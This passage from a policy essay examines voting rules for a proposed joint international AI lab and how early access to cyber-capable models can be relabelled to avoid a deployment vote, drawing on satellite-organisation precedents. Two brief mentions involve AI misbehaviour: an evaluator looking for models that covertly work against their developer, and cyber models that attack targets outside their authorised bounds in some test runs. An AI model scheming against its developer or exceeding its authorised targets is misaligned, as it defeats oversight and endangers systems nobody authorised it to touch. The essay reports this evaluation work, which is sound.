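But the lab might not have 100 votes for years, if ever. Forethought proposes selling 23 of the points in stages, to companies as well as countries, and giving companies no votes. The United States' 52 votes are two-thirds of 78, so it could pass a deployment vote by itself whenever the total was 78 or less.

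| Who votes | Total votes | US share | Votes the US needs from others for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The same, plus governments that have bought half the shares for sale | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Everyone, with governments holding all the shares | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

Forethought doesn't make clear whether countries in good standing would vote with their 10 points, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. If they did vote, the United States could deploy a model alone until other governments had bought more than one of the 23 points. It would keep that power permanently if companies bought 22 of those points.

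At that stage the United States would not need other governments' votes under the draft text, so it would have no reason to relabel anything. A condition found only in Forethought's summary would restrain it by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree. The United States would then need the agreement of five other governments from the first day, however the shares were spread, and relabelling would let it avoid seeking that agreement. This condition protects the small founders best but also gives the United States the most reason to relabel, so founders who insist on it should care just as much about the definition of deployment.

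A small founder such as New Zealand would gain less from relabelling early access. Shareholders other than the United States have at most 48 of the 100 votes between them, so New Zealand couldn't get even ordinary approval without US support. Relabelling would let it settle the matter with the United States instead of with most of the membership, which would be quicker but would leave it owing a favour.

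Someone also has to decide whether the label is right, and the draft doesn't list that among the major decisions. If it is an ordinary decision, the United States could vote that its accounts are a test. The other members might call this a breach and try to enforce the treaty, but enforcement requires a two-thirds vote.

Intelsat had a rule for such disputes. After 1973 its board settled procedural matters by simple majority and substantive ones by two-thirds, and the chairman ruled on which was which. Overruling him took two-thirds, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relies partly on conversations with language models. Under the same rule, if one member of a joint lab had 52% of the votes, the others could not overrule a chairman whom that member supported. The founders could instead reverse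 the rule and count early access as deployment unless members with two-thirds of the votes decided otherwise, so that calling it something else would not reduce the votes needed.

### Five names for early use

A label for early access is most convincing when it is partly true. For each of the five most likely labels, the table gives the part that is true and a fact that would show it had stopped being true.

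| Name | What is true in it | What would show it has stopped being true |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Somebody has to run the model before members can vote sensibly | The agency acts on an answer itself, instead of scoring it or passing it to the software's maker |
| Research | Nobody yet knows how the model behaves on this kind of work | The agency has its answer and keeps using the model |
| Pilot | A short trial shows whether the full service is worth having | The end date passes, or the staff who used to do the work move to other jobs |
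| Internal use | People on loan to the lab work for its director | Their home agency sets their tasks or receives their results |
| Emergency defence | An attack under way won't wait for a vote | The attack ends and the accounts stay open |

Outside evaluators test models without anyone benefiting directly from the results. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations study its models from the inside, with access to materials such as source code, training data and saved copies of unfinished models. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that a model could covertly work against its developer, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These evaluators' findings are about the model and don't immediately make any hospital safer.

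The White House's September request combined testing with use. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to review new models and to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The review is testing, but securing American systems while allies wait gives the United States a head start. A member of a joint lab that did the same could describe the whole period as testing, and the description would be partly true.

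Acting on a model's answer is a good sign that a test has turned into use, but the rule needs an exception for reporting flaws to the software's maker. ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that defends the EU institutions' computers, used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. The review measured the models' reliability and also alerted maintainers to real flaws. If reporting a flaw counted as deployment, testers would have a reason to keep it secret, which could leave hospitals in other countries exposed.

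The label "research" can cover more kinds of use. Anthropic called the first months of Mythos Preview a "research preview", yet the launch partners were using the model in their ordinary defensive work. The name may have affected who kept access in June, because the American order did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* describes confusion among the partners over whether the order covered research versions. Anthropic hasn't explained how it decided who kept access, so it is unclear whether the word "preview" made the difference. But if a joint lab ordered a halt that named only the released model, the preview could similarly stay in use.

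Pilots tend to grow. NATO's communications agency has used up to 300 billion tokens a month of OpenAI's models, in what the company calls "early use". (A token averages about three-quarters of an English word.) The figure overstates the work done, because it counts input as well as output and an AI agent rereads the same code many times, but this is still not a small trial. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, the agency's head, Dylan Browne, gave reasons that suit a pilot, such as learning what the models cost before buying more. He also gave one that doesn't, that they "enhance our operational advantage". A lab could fix a pilot's end date and amount of computing before it starts, so that changing either would need a new decision.

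An emergency can also be real and hard to end. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in network router software, then confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had observed. Because the attacks, flaws and fixes were specific, an emergency account could have closed when the fixes came out. Ukraine faces persistent attacks on civilian infrastructure that no single fix will end, so emergency access there would become ordinary access, even if it began in good faith. A joint lab's director might open emergency accounts for 14 days to counter a named attack, after which only the members could renew them.

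### Civil organisations that came to serve soldiers

The founding agreements of three space organisations included wording to limit military use. Soldiers came to use all three without any change to that wording.

Intelsat's 1971 agreement distinguished public telecommunications services, such as telephone calls and leased circuits, from specialised ones, such as radio navigation. It ruled out military purposes only for the specialised services. An army could therefore lease a circuit like any other customer, and American forces used Intelsat's satellites in the Gulf War of 1991. A joint lab would leave the same gap if it kept intelligence services out of a special tier but let them do the same work through ordinary accounts.

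Inmarsat, which governments set up in the 1970s to provide satellite communications for ships, had to act "exclusively for peaceful purposes", but warships carried its terminals. Its lawyers came to read the phrase as allowing armed forces to use the system in some circumstances, such as operations under a United Nations mandate. Coalition troops used it in the Gulf War. The lawyers' reading was defensible, since many governments take "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive rather than non-military, but Inmarsat was interpreting a limit on its own sales.

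The European Space Agency (ESA) has almost the same phrase in its 1975 convention, and for decades it kept mainly to science and civil applications. In the early 2000s it concluded that the convention didn't stop it from running programmes for defence and security bodies. At a meeting of ministers in November 2025, its member states openly funded European Resilience from Space, a programme meant for civilian, security and defence users.

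ESA's members changed their minds about what they wanted, as they were entitled to. The founders of a joint lab should worry instead about how Intelsat and Inmarsat changed, through individual sales and legal opinions that no meeting of governments had to approve. Gradual changes like these did little harm in satellite communications but could do a good deal in AI, because a model that can break into hospital networks is much more dangerous in the wrong hands than a telephone circuit. "Test" and "pilot" can be interpreted at least as loosely as "peaceful", and a lab would be applying them every week.

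### When early use is prudent

Relabelling is often dishonest, but the early use behind it may be sensible. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Those flaws existed before the model did, and a criminal could have found any of them. If the second member in the hospital example blocks the ten accounts until the vote, and an attacker gets into the records program in the meantime, the delay will have harmed patients.

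The benefit depends on repairs keeping up. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, not finding them. If the hospitals' technicians already have four months of repairs waiting, another two months of searching mostly gives the agency a longer list of unfixed flaws to keep secret.

Waiting can also produce a safer model. Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained to stay within the targets a researcher is authorised to attack. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that it went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, against 5.51% for the previous cyber model. OpenAI designed the test itself, so members of a joint lab would want somebody else to repeat it. But an agency about to use a model on live hospital systems has good reason to prefer the later version.

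Counting all early use as deployment might also leave members knowing less about it than a looser definition would. An agency that can't get the votes for deployment can send an analyst to the lab on loan, buy a rival's model, or ask its own government to classify the work. The lab would learn less from any of these than from logging every request made by ten accounts.

The incentive to disguise early access is a real drawback of rules that limit it, but it shouldn't decide the matter, because every rule leads some of the people who break it to hide what they do. How well they could hide would depend on where the model runs. If it runs only on the lab's computers, a secret search of a whole country's hospital software would show up as unexplained computing. The objection is much stronger where agencies hold the weights.

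The founders could make it matter less what an agency calls its early access by listing every account opened before the vote, whatever its purpose, in a register that all members can read. Each entry would set an end date and a cap on computing, and name who receives the results. An agency could still avoid the vote by calling its work research, but the other members would know about its access. Intelligence services would resist the register to protect their secrecy, and for them a rule that counts early use as deployment may be the only one that works.

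A faster vote would also help. Under Intelsat's first agreements, important decisions without unanimous support needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European votes. After 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, such as contracts and launches, and the United States could reach that without any Europeans. The analysts face a wait of about that length. A threshold that falls with time gives an impatient member a lawful reason to wait, but the largest member also learns that it only has to wait. A joint lab could shorten the deadline for narrow requests without lowering the threshold.

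### Whether sharing early access removes the motive

If the lab gave all nine founders' cyber agencies access at the same time, the defensive motive for going first would mostly disappear. New Zealand's hospitals are no less safe when Japan repairs the systems in its own, and they are safer if Japanese analysts report what they find. A member that suspects another will start early under some pretext has a reason to do the same, but it would lose that reason if everyone started together and could read the register.

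The intelligence motive would grow. With eight other agencies searching the same programs, a flaw that an American service hoped to exploit might last only days before somebody reported it, and the service would want those days to itself even more than before. The September request to withhold models from AISI suggests that this is plausible, because Britain is one of America's closest allies and its institute wanted the models for testing. It isn't proof, since the official's stated reason was to protect American systems and the request lasted only a few weeks. It isn't clear from the reports whether the request ended because it was doing too much diplomatic harm or because the Americans had finished securing what they wanted to secure.

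Sharing access would do nothing about a rival outside the lab, and it might make members more afraid of one. In June, American officials were reportedly concerned that a group linked to China had got into Mythos 5. Hayden Smith, a co-founder of the security company Hunted Labs, told Defense One that even thorough vetting would probably not keep Mythos out of the wrong hands. Giving nine agencies access instead of one would create more passwords that could be lost or stolen. A member that wanted to go alone could cite this risk, and the argument would be hard to answer. Shared accounts for agencies would also not settle which countries' companies got the model first.

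If all nine founders had equal early access, they could win the deployment vote honestly between them, so calling their use a "test" would save them only time and the work of reading the test results. But no founder would gain by asking whether it was still a test.

Countries outside the founding group would have to wait. Those in good standing would have promised not to train large models themselves, and their hospitals run much of the same software. Sharing among members would leave them where ENISA was in June, with an interest in the model but no access to it. A rule requiring every agency to report the flaws it finds to the software's maker would serve them better, because the repairs would reach their hospitals whether or not they ever got an account.
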